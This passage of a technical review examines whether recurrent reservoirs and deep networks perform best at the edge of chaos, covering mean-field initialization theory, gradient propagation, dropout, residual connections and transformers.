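The best-known positive result comes from Bertschinger and Natschläger's *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004). Each unit in their networks receives connections from K randomly chosen units, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. All units also receive the same external signal, which switches at random between two values. A unit outputs 1 if its total input is at least zero and −1 otherwise. One example network has 250 units and K = 4.

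Suppose two copies of a network receive the same input but differ in the state of one unit. That unit connects to K others on average, and each of them changes its output with some probability P, so the copies differ in about K·P units at the next step. The differences die out if K·P is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1, which puts the boundary between order and chaos at P = 1/K. With K = 4, a network is at the boundary when changing one input to a unit alters its output a quarter of the time.

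In Bertschinger and Natschläger's main test, a linear readout had to report, after various delays, whether the number of high values among three successive inputs was odd. This parity task is strongly nonlinear because changing any one of the three values changes the answer. They measured how much information the output carried about the correct answer and added this up over the delays. The total was highest near the boundary between order and chaos, and they concluded that such networks can perform complex computations on time-varying signals only near this boundary. The boundary did not explain why performance also fell as the constant part of the input grew, and Legenstein and Maass write that the reason is unclear.

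In *At the Edge of Chaos*, Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein extended the result to units that output 0 or 1, to weights with a nonzero mean, and to K values of 5 and 10. Besides parity, they tested 50 randomly chosen functions of the last five input bits. Networks near the boundary again did best. When they started networks deep in either phase and gradually rescaled the weights until K·P reached 1, performance on parity rose to that of networks that started at the boundary.

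They also calculated a quantity that should predict this pattern. They started with the difference in activity between two copies of the network whose inputs differ on a tenth of the time steps. They then subtracted the difference that would persist even with identical inputs, which is zero in the ordered phase and large in the chaotic phase, and the immediate effect of the latest input, which requires no memory. The remainder is the difference that the network's connections preserve from earlier inputs, and it peaked very close to the boundary.

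These experiments tested each network on many tasks after training only its readout. Natschläger and colleagues note that a network designed for one particular task would not do well in such a comparison. Their finding therefore concerns general-purpose reservoirs, and the best setting for a single task may not be at the edge of chaos.

### Spiking neurons

Legenstein and Maass (2007), in *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, asked whether the rule also holds for more realistic neurons. They simulated circuits of 540 spiking neurons on a three-dimensional grid. A fifth of the neurons were inhibitory, and nearby neurons were more likely to be connected. They varied the range and strength of the connections to get 90 types of circuit, and generated 20 circuits of each type. Each input was a noisy version of one of 80 patterns, each made up of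 four 200-millisecond spike trains. The task was to classify the pattern into one of two classes using a linear readout.

To locate the edge, they ran each circuit twice with the same input and internal noise, but delayed a single input spike by half a millisecond in one run. They estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent from how the difference between the runs grew or decayed. On a map of connection range against strength, the line where the exponent was zero ran through the region of best performance. Large differences between the inputs did not locate that region, because for most settings their effects persisted long after the inputs had become identical.

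Legenstein and Maass nevertheless called the edge an unsatisfactory predictor. A line on the map cannot show how wide the region of good performance is, or why other settings do badly. They also found that the best settings for classifying spike patterns and for computing with firing rates could lie in different places on the same map. The edge is the same whichever task the readout learns, so it can match at most one of these places.

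Their replacement uses two counts. The first is the number of linearly independent activity states that a circuit produces for many different inputs. A higher count lets a readout assign outputs to inputs more freely. The second is the same count for many noisy versions of a few inputs. A lower count is better here, because a circuit that responds differently to every bit of noise will generalize badly. Ordered circuits had too few independent states for different inputs, while chaotic circuits had too many for noisy copies of the same input. The first count minus the second predicted performance across the map quite well, although Legenstein and Maass knew of no theoretical reason for subtracting them.

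### Information transfer near the edge

Boedecker, Obst and colleagues (2011), in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos*, tried to measure directly what happens inside a reservoir as it nears chaos. They used 150 tanh units with weak input and varied the connections over a range corresponding to gains from about 0.4 to 3.9, with 50 random networks at each setting.

Memory capacity varied a lot from network to network but generally rose as the exponent approached zero. It peaked very close to zero and then dropped rapidly.

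The other test was a standard benchmark called NARMA, in which the readout must imitate a system whose next output depends on its own past and on the product of the present input and the input 29 steps earlier. The task needs both memory and multiplication. An error of 1 is as bad as always guessing the average. The error was about 0.8 for exponents between −0.9 and −0.4 and reached its lowest value, 0.41, at an exponent of −0.081. Closer to the edge it rose as high as 142, at an exponent of −0.011, and it stayed around 2 in the chaotic regime. Tanh activities never exceed 1 in size, so errors that large probably came from very large readout weights. The team fitted the readout without the penalty on large weights that many engineers add.

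Boedecker and colleagues then calculated two quantities from information theory. Information transfer is how much one unit's present activity helps predict another unit's next activity, beyond what the other unit's own past predicts. Information storage is how much a unit's own past helps predict its next activity. Both were barely measurable for exponents below −0.2, rose sharply near zero and fell again between 0 and about 0.05. The team took this to explain why the edge is useful. That explanation fits the memory result well but the NARMA result less well, because the lowest NARMA error came before the peak and the error was already very large at −0.011.

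Matzner (2017) also found in experiments that echo state networks performed best at the edge of chaos.

### Good performance far from the edge

Matsumura and Haga measured how performance on the XOR task varied with spectral radius and input strength. Networks of 200 to 1,000 units scored high across a broad region of the ordered phase. With a spectral radius of 0.8, well short of chaos, the network performed XOR well over a wide range of input strengths. The score fell to zero once the network became chaotic. It was also zero when the input was too weak to reach the nonlinear part of the tanh function, and it dropped when the input was strong enough to drive the units to their limits of −1 and 1.

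In the ordered phase, performance therefore depended mainly on passing from a nearly linear regime to a nonlinear one at a critical input strength. This change is unrelated to the onset of chaos. It gets more abrupt as the network grows, which suggests a sudden jump in an infinitely large network. The critical input strength grows as the cube root of the noise inside the network, so a thousandfold reduction in noise lowers it tenfold. This scaling would be expected if the noise has to be smaller than the first nonlinear term of tanh, which is proportional to the cube of the unit's input. Even very weak nonlinearity is enough for XOR if the network is large and the noise is small.

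Most of the simulations that support the edge use tanh units. Carroll studied reservoirs with other kinds of unit and found examples in which moving toward the edge does harm. In reservoirs of 100 units with a cubic polynomial response, activity can blow up while the largest exponent is still negative, because a brief period of growth can carry the activity too far to recover.

In one task, the reservoir received x from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, x, y and z, and the readout had to estimate z. With one set of polynomial coefficients, the error was smallest just before the reservoir became unstable, as the rule predicts, but with another set it was smallest further from instability. In both cases, the reservoir's entropy, which measures the variety of the units' joint patterns of rising and falling, increased toward the edge.

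Carroll traced the harm to a loss of synchronization between the reservoir and the Lorenz system. Estimating z works well when the reservoir's state is a smooth function of the Lorenz system's state. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, calculated from its Lyapunov exponents of roughly 0.9, 0 and −14.6. If differences between reservoir states decay faster than the rate of 14.6, the combined system has the same dimension. Closer to the reservoir's edge, these differences decay more slowly and the dimension rises. For example, a largest reservoir exponent of −2 would raise it to about 2.45. The reservoir's activity then contains structure that the Lorenz system does not have, and the errors increase.

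In another experiment, Carroll drove a different polynomial reservoir with a fast-changing chaotic map and trained the readout to reproduce another of the map's variables. The reservoir stayed synchronized near the edge, but it responded more slowly and its signals lost the high frequencies needed for the task. It therefore performed worse there, even though its memory was longer. When Carroll drove the same reservoir with the Lorenz signal, which changes more smoothly, the error was smallest at the edge.

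Carroll searched at random for coefficients that would give examples of both kinds, so the study shows that the exceptions exist but not how common they are. It covers only the fitting of continuous signals and leaves open whether classification tasks need the same kind of synchronization.

### Networks with no edge to find

For some networks, changing the strength of the connections cannot bring them to an edge of chaos at all. Nicola (2025), in *The Coupling Strength Is a Scale Parameter in Threshold Power-Law Reservoirs*, studied units whose firing rate is zero for negative activations and z^k for a positive activation z. The power k is a fixed positive number other than 1. The activations follow

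dz/dt = −z + g·ω·f(z),

where f is the firing-rate function and ω a random matrix. Dividing every activation by g^(1/(1−k)) makes g disappear from the equation. For k = 1/2, the case that Nicola tested most, this means that doubling g makes all the activity four times larger and changes nothing else. A network of this kind that is chaotic at one positive value of g is chaotic at all of them.

The same step applies after training. Nicola trains the network to generate a chosen signal by itself, with the readout's output fed back into the network. If a set of readout and feedback weights achieves a certain accuracy at one value of g, rescaled versions of those weights achieve exactly the same accuracy at every other positive value. Nicola checked this in simulations by training a network with k = 1/2 at a gain of 1.1 to imitate the Rössler system, a chaotic model with three variables, and then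 converting the solution to a gain of 1.9.

The theorem guarantees that an equally good solution exists, but not that training will find it. Nicola warns that training may miss the solution if g is very small and the learning method does not adjust the scale of its weights. Training worked only for powers below 1, since activity in networks with larger powers either grew without bound or died out. The theorem excludes k = 1, the rectified linear unit common in deep learning, because g does not cancel in that case. It also assumes no external input. With an input of fixed size, the rescaling that removes g changes the size of the input instead, so for k = 1/2 a larger g has the same effect as a weaker input.

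Nicola's result can't show whether chaos helps or hurts, because these networks are equally chaotic at every positive g. It does show that adjusting g within that range can't bring them closer to the edge of chaos.

### Tasks, units and input strengths

The conflicting results on tanh networks make more sense when one compares how long the reservoir retains differences with the delay the task requires. In Boedecker and colleagues' experiment, about a tenth of a difference would remain after 29 steps at the best exponent for NARMA, −0.081, but only about a hundred-thousandth would remain at an exponent of −0.4. Matsumura and Haga's XOR task needs ten steps, after which about a tenth remains with weak input and a spectral radius of 0.8. This is a rough estimate, since the exponent describes the slowest-fading differences, but it suggests that longer delays favor networks closer to the edge,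 as Schuecker and colleagues found for memory in the regime of growth without chaos. Experiments on a brain-inspired chip also found that a critical point helped with complex tasks but not simple ones, though that point separated activity that dies out from activity that sustains itself.

A reservoir that is closer to the edge than its task requires responds more slowly and takes longer to lose irrelevant differences, and a small change in the input can push it into chaos or instability. Carroll's polynomial map reservoir, for instance, became unstable at a lower setting with the Lorenz signal than with the fast-changing map.

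Memory peaked most clearly in tanh networks with weak input, where the units respond almost linearly and the connections alone determine how long a signal lasts. For nonlinear tasks, Matsumura and Haga's results show that raising the input strength can matter more than moving closer to chaos.

Reservoirs can also work well far from the edge of chaos. Jalan and colleagues describe one with a spectral radius of only 0.18 that learned the behavior of two coupled oscillators. After training, it predicted that the oscillations would stop when the coupling fell to about 3.62, close to the true value of 3.6. The readout's output replaces the input after training, which adds a loop to the network. The trained system can then oscillate by itself, even though the reservoir without that loop is deep in its ordered phase. A trained network's position relative to the edge can therefore be very different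 from its reservoir's.

Jalan and colleagues still describe the view that reservoirs perform best only at the edge of chaos as widely accepted, but they cite Carroll's work as showing that it does not always hold. The experiments support the narrower claim that reservoirs of tanh or threshold units often perform best near the edge, usually slightly on the stable side, when the task depends on inputs from many steps back and the input is not strong enough to dominate the network. Tuning a reservoir for such a task may well place it near its edge of chaos, but good performance alone does not show that a network is near the edge.

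## Order and chaos across the layers of a deep network at initialization

A reservoir keeps its random initial weights, while most deep networks start with random weights and adjust all of them during training. If a network has dozens of layers, the scale of its initial weights can determine whether it learns at all. A theory published in 2016 explains why, using the boundary between ordered and chaotic feedforward networks.

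Deep networks learn by gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a single number measuring the network's error on some examples. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate it, starts at the output and works back toward the input, multiplying by the transposed Jacobian of one layer after another. If these multiplications keep shrinking the gradient, the early layers hardly change during training, a problem called vanishing gradients. If they keep enlarging it, the weight changes become so large that training breaks down, a problem called exploding gradients.

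### The size of a signal

Take a feedforward network with N units in every layer. Unit i of layer l receives the total input

h_i(l) = Σ_j W_ij·φ(h_j(l−1)) + b_i,

where φ is the curve that turns a unit's input into its activity, and b_i is a bias, a constant that shifts the unit's input. Initialization draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σw²/N, and each bias from one with mean zero and variance σb².

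Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, applied mean-field theory to this network. As in the recurrent model, each unit's input follows a normal distribution with mean zero when N is large, which leaves only the variance q(l) to find. Each of the N terms in the sum contributes σw²/N times the squared activity of a unit in the layer before, and the bias contributes σb². Therefore

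q(l) = σw²·E[φ(√q(l−1)·z)²] + σb²,

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution and E is the average over it. This is simpler than the mean-field theory of recurrent networks. Each layer has its own weights, so a unit's activity never feeds back into its own input, and the variance in one layer follows directly from the variance in the layer before.

For tanh units, q(l) quickly approaches a fixed value q*, often within four layers. If there are no biases and σw² is below 1, q* is zero and every signal dies out. Otherwise q* is positive and doesn't depend on the input, so after a few layers only the pattern of activity across the units, not its overall size, can carry information about the input.

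### Two inputs in the same network

To see how long that information lasts, Poole and colleagues followed two inputs through the same network. Let c(l) be the correlation between the two patterns of activity in layer l. It is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Once both signals have reached the variance q*,

c(l) = (σw²·E[φ(u₁)·φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q*,

where u₁ and u₂ are normally distributed with variance q* and correlation c(l−1). The bias term makes the two patterns more alike, because the biases are the same for both inputs. The curved shape of φ makes them less alike.

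Identical inputs always produce identical activity, so c = 1 is a fixed point of this recursion. Whether it is stable depends on what happens to a small difference. Suppose the two signals differ by δ_j at unit j. The outputs of that unit then differ by about φ′(h_j)·δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of the curve. Adding up the squares of these differences, each multiplied by a squared weight of average size σw²/N, shows that each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two signals by

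χ = σw²·E[φ′(√q*·z)²].

When χ is below 1, the network is in its ordered phase. Small differences shrink, c(l) approaches 1, and all inputs end up producing the same activity. When χ is above 1, the network is chaotic. Similar inputs drift apart until their correlation reaches a limit c* below 1, and very different inputs reach the same limit. A deep chaotic network therefore also loses the information about which inputs were alike.

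The curve χ = 1 separates the ordered and chaotic phases in a plot of weight variance against bias variance. For tanh units, it starts at σw² = 1 and σb² = 0 and bends toward larger weight variances as the bias variance grows, passing close to σw² = 1.95 at σb² = 0.09. Half the logarithm of χ corresponds to the largest Lyapunov exponent, with layers in place of time steps. Poole and colleagues call the behavior transient chaos because a feedforward network has a fixed number of layers.

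"Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos" (Poole et al., 2016) focuses mainly on the advantages of chaos. When a circle of inputs passes through a random tanh network in the ordered phase, it contracts layer by layer. In the chaotic phase, it becomes a tangled curve whose curvature grows exponentially with depth. The paper also proves that a network with a single hidden layer would need an enormous number of units to compute such functions. These results show that chaotic networks can represent very complicated functions, but they don't show that training can find useful ones.

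### Gradients and the ReLU example

Training depends partly on the gradient, which passes through the same layers in reverse. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) shows by calculation that each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ, the same factor as for small differences between inputs. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size on the line between them. The derivation treats the weights in the backward calculation as independent of those in the forward one, which isn't strictly true. Even so, in random networks of 240 layers with 300 units each, the measured gradients vanished and exploded at close to the predicted rates.

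The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the simplest example. It outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so its slope is either 0 or 1. Half of the inputs are positive on average, which gives χ = σw²/2. The table shows how much the mean squared gradient changes between the last layer and the first.

| σw² | χ | Change over 50 layers | Change over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
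| 1.8 | 0.9 | × 0.005 | × 0.00003 |
| 1.98 | 0.99 | × 0.61 | × 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | none | none |
| 2.02 | 1.01 | × 1.6 | × 2.7 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | × 117 | × 13,800 |

A 1% change in the weight variance barely matters at these depths, but a 10% change can ruin training. Engineers have used σw² = 2 for ReLU networks since 2015, when He and colleagues derived it by requiring that signals keep their variance from layer to layer.

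For ReLU, the edge is the single point σw² = 2, σb² = 0 instead of a line. The variance recursion is q(l) = (σw²/2)·q(l−1) + σb², so at σw² = 2 any bias variance would make the activity grow with every layer. Without biases, increasing the weights of a ReLU network multiplies all of its activity by a common factor and leaves the correlation between two inputs unchanged. Above σw² = 2, the distance between two signals grows only because both signals grow. This is closer to the blow-up that Carroll found in some reservoirs than to the chaos of a tanh network. Schoenholz and colleagues left ReLU out of their theory because its variance doesn't always settle at a fixed value.

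### How deep a network can be and still train

Away from the line, the gap between c(l) and its limit c* shrinks in proportion to e^(−l/ξ), where the depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the gap falls to about 37% of its size. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ, which is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 100 layers at χ = 0.99. ξ grows to infinity toward the line from either side. The corresponding depth scale for a single input's variance stays short everywhere for tanh units, so only information about how inputs compare can persist to great depth.

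Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesized that a network can train only if information about its inputs reaches the output and information about the gradient reaches the first layers. To test this, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with weight variances between 1 and 4 and a bias variance of 0.05, to recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). The networks could be trained up to a depth of about 6ξ. This rule gives a limit of about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ = 0.99.

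The same limit held for both datasets, for two training algorithms and for training runs of 200 to 14,000 steps. Networks closer to the line also appeared to learn faster. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for the factor of six. They studied whether a network could fit its training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that networks near the line generalize better. It does show that a network as shallow as 20 layers trains well far from the line, much as a reservoir can work well deep in its ordered phase when its task needs only a short memory.

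### Why the line is not enough

Setting χ = 1 keeps the gradient's squared size constant on average, but the gradient can still grow enormously in some directions while shrinking toward zero in most. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) analyzes the input-output Jacobian of a whole network. The Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small input differences in different directions, and their mean square is χ^L for a network of L layers. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that every singular value is close to 1.

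Networks with normally distributed weights don't achieve dynamical isometry, even on the critical line, because the largest squared singular value of the input-output Jacobian grows in proportion to depth. For ReLU it is about 2e·L, or roughly 1,100 at 200 layers, so a small perturbation in the most sensitive direction grows about 33-fold while the mean squared singular value remains 1.

Orthogonal weights can fix this for some types of unit. An orthogonal matrix rotates a vector without changing its length, so in a linear network every singular value is exactly 1. Pennington and colleagues calculated what happens with "hard tanh" units, which are linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside that range. If a fraction p of the units are in the linear range, the largest singular value starts to grow only beyond about p/(1−p) layers, which is 99 layers when p is 0.99. Making the signals smaller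 raises p further. In ReLU networks p is always one half, so no choice of starting weights gives isometry.

Pennington and colleagues then trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, using tanh and ReLU units and both kinds of weights. The networks' ranking by learning speed was the same for several training algorithms and closely matched how near each network was to isometry at initialization. Networks with isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than those without it, and well-initialized networks of S-shaped units consistently outperformed ReLU networks.

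Position along the line also affects training. Moving toward larger weight and bias variances raises q*, which pushes tanh units onto the flat parts of their curve. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) found that, far enough along the line, this saturation prevents networks from learning well within about 100 passes through the training data. Learning deteriorated gradually, unlike the abrupt change in behavior at the edge of chaos.

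A larger q* also makes inputs converge faster on the edge-of-chaos line. The linear part of the recursion preserves small differences between inputs there, but the curvature of tanh still reduces them. If ε is 1 minus the correlation between two inputs, it falls from ε₀ to about ε₀/(1 + κ·ε₀·l) after l layers, where κ increases with q*. When κ·l is 2, two uncorrelated inputs (ε₀ = 1) end up at ε ≈ 0.33, while a pair with ε₀ = 0.001 hardly changes.

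Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, measured how much information about the similarity of two inputs survives 40 or more layers. This information stayed constant along the line up to about this much compression and fell beyond it. Very small signals avoid compression, but they make a tanh network almost linear, and a linear network of any depth can compute only what a single layer can. Caesar therefore recommends the largest q* within this limit, which is 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.

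### Networks of finite width

The theory so far assumes infinitely wide layers. In a layer of N units, the average that defines χ fluctuates by a relative amount of about 1/√N, so each layer multiplies the distance between two inputs by a slightly different factor. Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk with one step per layer.

A product of random factors typically shrinks even when the factors have a mean of one. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks stays the same. But a typical network has as many factors of 0.9 as of 1.1, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so after 100 layers its squared distance has fallen to about 60% of its initial value. The average doesn't fall because the squared distance grows in a minority of networks with more factors of 1.1 than 0.9.

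For a tanh network with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar calculates that the logarithm changes by ln χ − 1.68/N per layer on average, which is twice the largest Lyapunov exponent. A typical network is therefore at the edge of chaos when χ is slightly above 1, which requires a weight variance about 8/N larger than infinite-width theory predicts. In simulations at N = 64, the shift was 0.14, compared with a predicted 0.12, and from N = 256 upward the simulations matched the prediction. With orthogonal weights, which cause smaller fluctuations, the shift was about a quarter as large.

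Researchers had disagreed about whether the edge moves from its infinite-width position. Calculations found no shift, while simulations found a transition at larger weight variances. According to Caesar, the calculations averaged over many networks and the simulations followed single ones. The average distance has its own critical point, slightly below the infinite-width edge. Since an engineer trains one network, the relevant distance is the typical one, not the average.

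Correcting the infinite-width edge has a large effect on gradients in narrow, deep networks. With 64 units per layer, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its original size on the infinite-width edge and 0.83 on the corrected edge. The correction had a much smaller effect on accuracy. Caesar trained 100 tanh networks of this width on MNIST for each initialization rule, with two passes through the data.

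| Starting weights | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| σw² = 1/3, the default in PyTorch | 11% | 11% |
| σw² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| σw² = 2 | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Infinite-width edge, chosen q* | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Finite-width edge, chosen q* | 95.2% | 90.3% |

An accuracy of 11% is no better than guessing. At 96 layers, the two edge rules did much better than the others, but the difference between those two was within statistical error. Most of the gain came from the choice of q* and from a smaller first layer, which both rules share. The finite-width correction is therefore well supported as a description of where the edge is, and its practical benefit in these tests was slightly faster training. The tests covered only small image datasets and networks without the residual connections and normalization layers that most deep networks now have.

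### Dropout

Dropout, a training method that silences a random selection of units at each step, removes the edge of chaos. If the same input passes through a network twice with different units silenced, the two patterns of activity differ, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and no choice of variances makes the depth scale infinite. In Schoenholz and colleagues' experiments, silencing 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

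Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, worked out how the depth scale at the former edge depends on the dropout rate. Reducing a small dropout rate a hundredfold makes the depth scale about ten times longer for smooth activation functions such as tanh, but only about 4.6 times longer for those with a kink, such as ReLU. The difference arises because two almost identical inputs to a ReLU can lie on opposite sides of zero, so the unit passes one and blocks the other.

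The same feature affects ReLU networks without dropout. At their critical point, the difference between two inputs falls with depth l as 1/l², compared with 1/l in a tanh network. At this rate, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.99 after 50 layers.

Fernandez Sarmiento used the theory to argue for concentrating dropout in a few layers. The case for putting those layers near the input was separate, and was based on how many later layers each silenced unit affects. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, moving a block of dropout from the first three layers to the last three lowered final test accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%. This supports the placement more than the scaling laws, which describe networks before training. After 35 passes through the data, the correlation between different images in the last layer of a twelve-layer network had fallen from 0.90 to 0.76, further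 from the 0.98 that the theory predicts for very deep networks.

### Residual connections and normalization

Most modern deep networks avoid the problem by changing the architecture. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its result, so x becomes x + F(x). The Jacobian of such a layer is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of F, so the gradient can pass back through the identity part even if the Jacobian of F is close to zero.

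Residual connections prevent vanishing gradients but can make exploding ones worse. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, illustrate this with a network that has one linear unit and the same weight w in every layer. With residual connections, its output after L layers is (1 + w)^L times its input, so at w = 1 every layer doubles the difference between two inputs. When they trained 32-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, adding residual connections alone slowed learning.

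Normalization layers counteract the growth by rescaling the activity to a standard size. In the common pre-LayerNorm arrangement, each layer computes x + F(LayerNorm(x)) and adds about the same amount of variance, so the variance q is roughly proportional to the number of layers passed. Because F receives a rescaled copy of x, a small difference in x affects F less when q is large. The layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by about 1 + a/q, where a is proportional to the weight variance. Since q is also proportional to the weight variance, the weight variance cancels, leaving a factor of about 1 + 1/l at layer l. Over 100 layers, these factors multiply to about 100, whereas a constant factor of 1.1 would give almost 14,000.

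*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Doshi and colleagues as showing that pre-LayerNorm residual networks are critical for any weight initialization, meaning that their gradients don't grow or shrink exponentially with depth. A plain network is critical only along a line of initialization settings, which an engineer has to find. Residual connections and normalization together remove this restriction, so the weight variance no longer separates an ordered phase from a chaotic one.

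Bachlechner and colleagues went further and multiplied each F by a number α that starts at zero and changes during training. Each layer therefore starts by copying its input, which gives the network perfect dynamical isometry. This let them train fully connected networks of up to 10,000 layers, and their 32-layer networks fitted the training data 7 to 15 times faster than the alternatives. The results were mixed for image networks that already trained well, with error falling from 6.24% to 5.93% in a 110-layer network but rising from 6.27% to 6.58% in a 56-layer one.

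A network computes nothing while it copies its input, but its Lyapunov exponent is zero because copying preserves every difference between inputs exactly. A zero exponent alone therefore doesn't mean that a system is at the edge of chaos, as the logistic map at r = 3 also shows.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers. They alternate between attention layers, which mix information between tokens, and small feedforward networks that process each token separately. Mixing tends to make the tokens' representations alike. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* showed that these representations can become nearly identical in a deep transformer before any training, and that this "rank collapse" hinders learning.

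Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, extended the 2016 theory to transformers. They treated the tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers, starting with the same angle between every pair. In the ordered phase the particles attract one another and collapse onto a line. In the chaotic phase they repel one another until they are evenly spread out. The phase depends on the weight variances and on the strengths of the attention layers, the feedforward layers and the residual connections.

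In a plain deep network, gradients begin to explode exactly where chaos begins. Cowsik and colleagues found that in transformers the onset of chaos and the onset of exploding gradients are separate boundaries, giving four phases. A transformer can be ordered with exploding gradients, for example, or chaotic with vanishing ones. They calculated two Lyapunov exponents before training, one for the angles between tokens and one for the gradients. In their experiments, these exponents predicted the final test loss well, and the loss was lowest where both were zero.

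This is stronger evidence for the edge of chaos than the 2016 experiments gave, because it concerns performance on new examples as well as the ability to train. But Cowsik and colleagues studied a different kind of chaos, asking whether the tokens within one input become more or less alike, whereas Poole and colleagues compared two inputs to a network. The best networks also had to meet a condition on gradients that the order-chaos boundary doesn't guarantee. The calculations assume a single attention head per layer, while practical transformers use many.

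Engineers can also keep signals stable without locating the boundary between order and chaos. *Transformers Get Stable* gives a scheme for setting the initial weights and scales so that activations and gradients keep a variance of one throughout the network. The scheme made it possible to train transformers with 1,000 layers.

Alekseev studied transformers without normalization. Some recent models replace LayerNorm with an S-shaped function applied to each number separately, such as tanh(αx), where α is learned. This function also limits the size of the signal, but as the variance q grows, its sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/√q, more slowly than LayerNorm's 1/q. Block b (one attention layer and one feedforward layer) therefore multiplies the squared gradient by about 1 + k/√b instead of 1 + k/b. If k is 0.5 in both cases, 100 blocks enlarge the squared gradient about 11-fold with LayerNorm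 and about 6,000-fold with the S-shaped function.

The predicted gradients were usually within about 25% of the measured ones in the middle and deep layers of a 128-block image transformer. When trained on small photographs, the models without LayerNorm were more sensitive to depth and to the scale of the initial weights. Starting with a smaller α, which flattens the curve and reduces gradient growth, let them train stably over a wider range of depths and learning rates.

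## Whether layer depth can stand in for time

The theory of initialization treats a stack of layers as a dynamical system, with layer l in place of time step t. If depth can stand in for time, a deep network on its critical line shares at least a mathematical property with a recurrent network at the edge of chaos. In very wide networks the critical line and the edge of chaos do coincide, but much of what happens in a recurrent network at the edge of chaos has no counterpart across the layers of a deep network.

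### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network that updates in discrete steps can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network by making a copy of its units for every time step and connecting each copy to the next with the weight matrix W. The unrolled network has one layer per time step and computes exactly what the recurrent network computes. It uses the same matrix in every layer, while an ordinary deep network has a different matrix in each.

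Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, use unrolling to treat both kinds of network with nearly the same equations. The parts correspond as follows:

| Recurrent network | Deep feedforward network |
|---|---|
| time step t | layer l |
| one matrix W, reused at every step | a fresh matrix for every layer |
| gain g | σw, the square root of the weight variance |
| starting state | input |
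| external input that changes at every step | biases, drawn afresh for every layer |

Each layer of a deep network applies the same biases to any two inputs, just as two copies of a driven recurrent network receive the same changing input. The shared biases suppress chaos as the shared input does, so the critical line for tanh units shifts toward larger weight variances as the bias variance grows.

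Reservoirs and deep feedforward networks also require different dynamics. A reservoir must eventually forget its starting state because it receives information while it runs, whereas a deep feedforward network receives all its information as its starting state, so forgetting that state means forgetting the input. The ordered phase, which gives a reservoir its echo state property, therefore makes a sufficiently deep feedforward network useless.

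### The linear case

The difference between shared and fresh weights is easiest to see in a network without biases, where each unit outputs its total input and the weights have variance σ²/N.

With a new random matrix in each layer, every unit sums N randomly weighted terms, and each layer multiplies the mean squared activity by σ². The length of the activity vector therefore scales as σ^L over L layers. With one shared matrix W, the activity after L steps is W^L times the starting state. Almost any starting state has some component along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, and repeated multiplication makes that component dominate. The long-run growth factor per step is then the spectral radius of W, which approaches σ in large networks. In both cases, signals die out if σ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

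This agreement depends on the network being large and its weights being random, which rules out special arrangements like the following. In a network of two units, matrix A sets the first unit to twice the second unit's previous activity and sets the second unit to zero. Matrix B does the same with the units swapped. A network that reuses either matrix at every step reaches zero activity within two steps. But if only the first unit starts out active and the network alternates between the matrices, beginning with B, its activity doubles at every step.

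Burda, Nowak and Swiech (2012), in *New spectral relations between products and powers of isotropic random matrices*, proved that a product of n independent random matrices has the same eigenvalue distribution as the nth power of a single one when the matrices are infinitely large and favor no direction. At σ = 1, for example, about 63% of the eigenvalues are smaller than 0.1 in magnitude after ten factors, whether the factors are independent or repeated.

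Eigenvalues describe what happens when a network applies a matrix repeatedly. A deep network applies its product of matrices only once, so the singular values, which measure how much a single pass stretches each direction, matter more. Dubach and Peled (2019) proved in *On Words of non-Hermitian Random Matrices* that the limiting distribution of the singular values also depends only on the number of factors. At σ = 1 and 100 factors, the squared singular values have a mean of 1 but range from 0 to about 273.

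In networks of finite size, repeating one matrix gives a different eigenvalue distribution from multiplying fresh matrices. Burda and colleagues found in simulations that the difference appears at the outer edge of the distribution, where the largest eigenvalues, which set the long-run growth, are. Dubach and Peled showed that the sum of the eigenvalues varies more from one random draw to another when the matrix repeats. For 100 factors, its variance is 100 times as large as for a product of fresh matrices.

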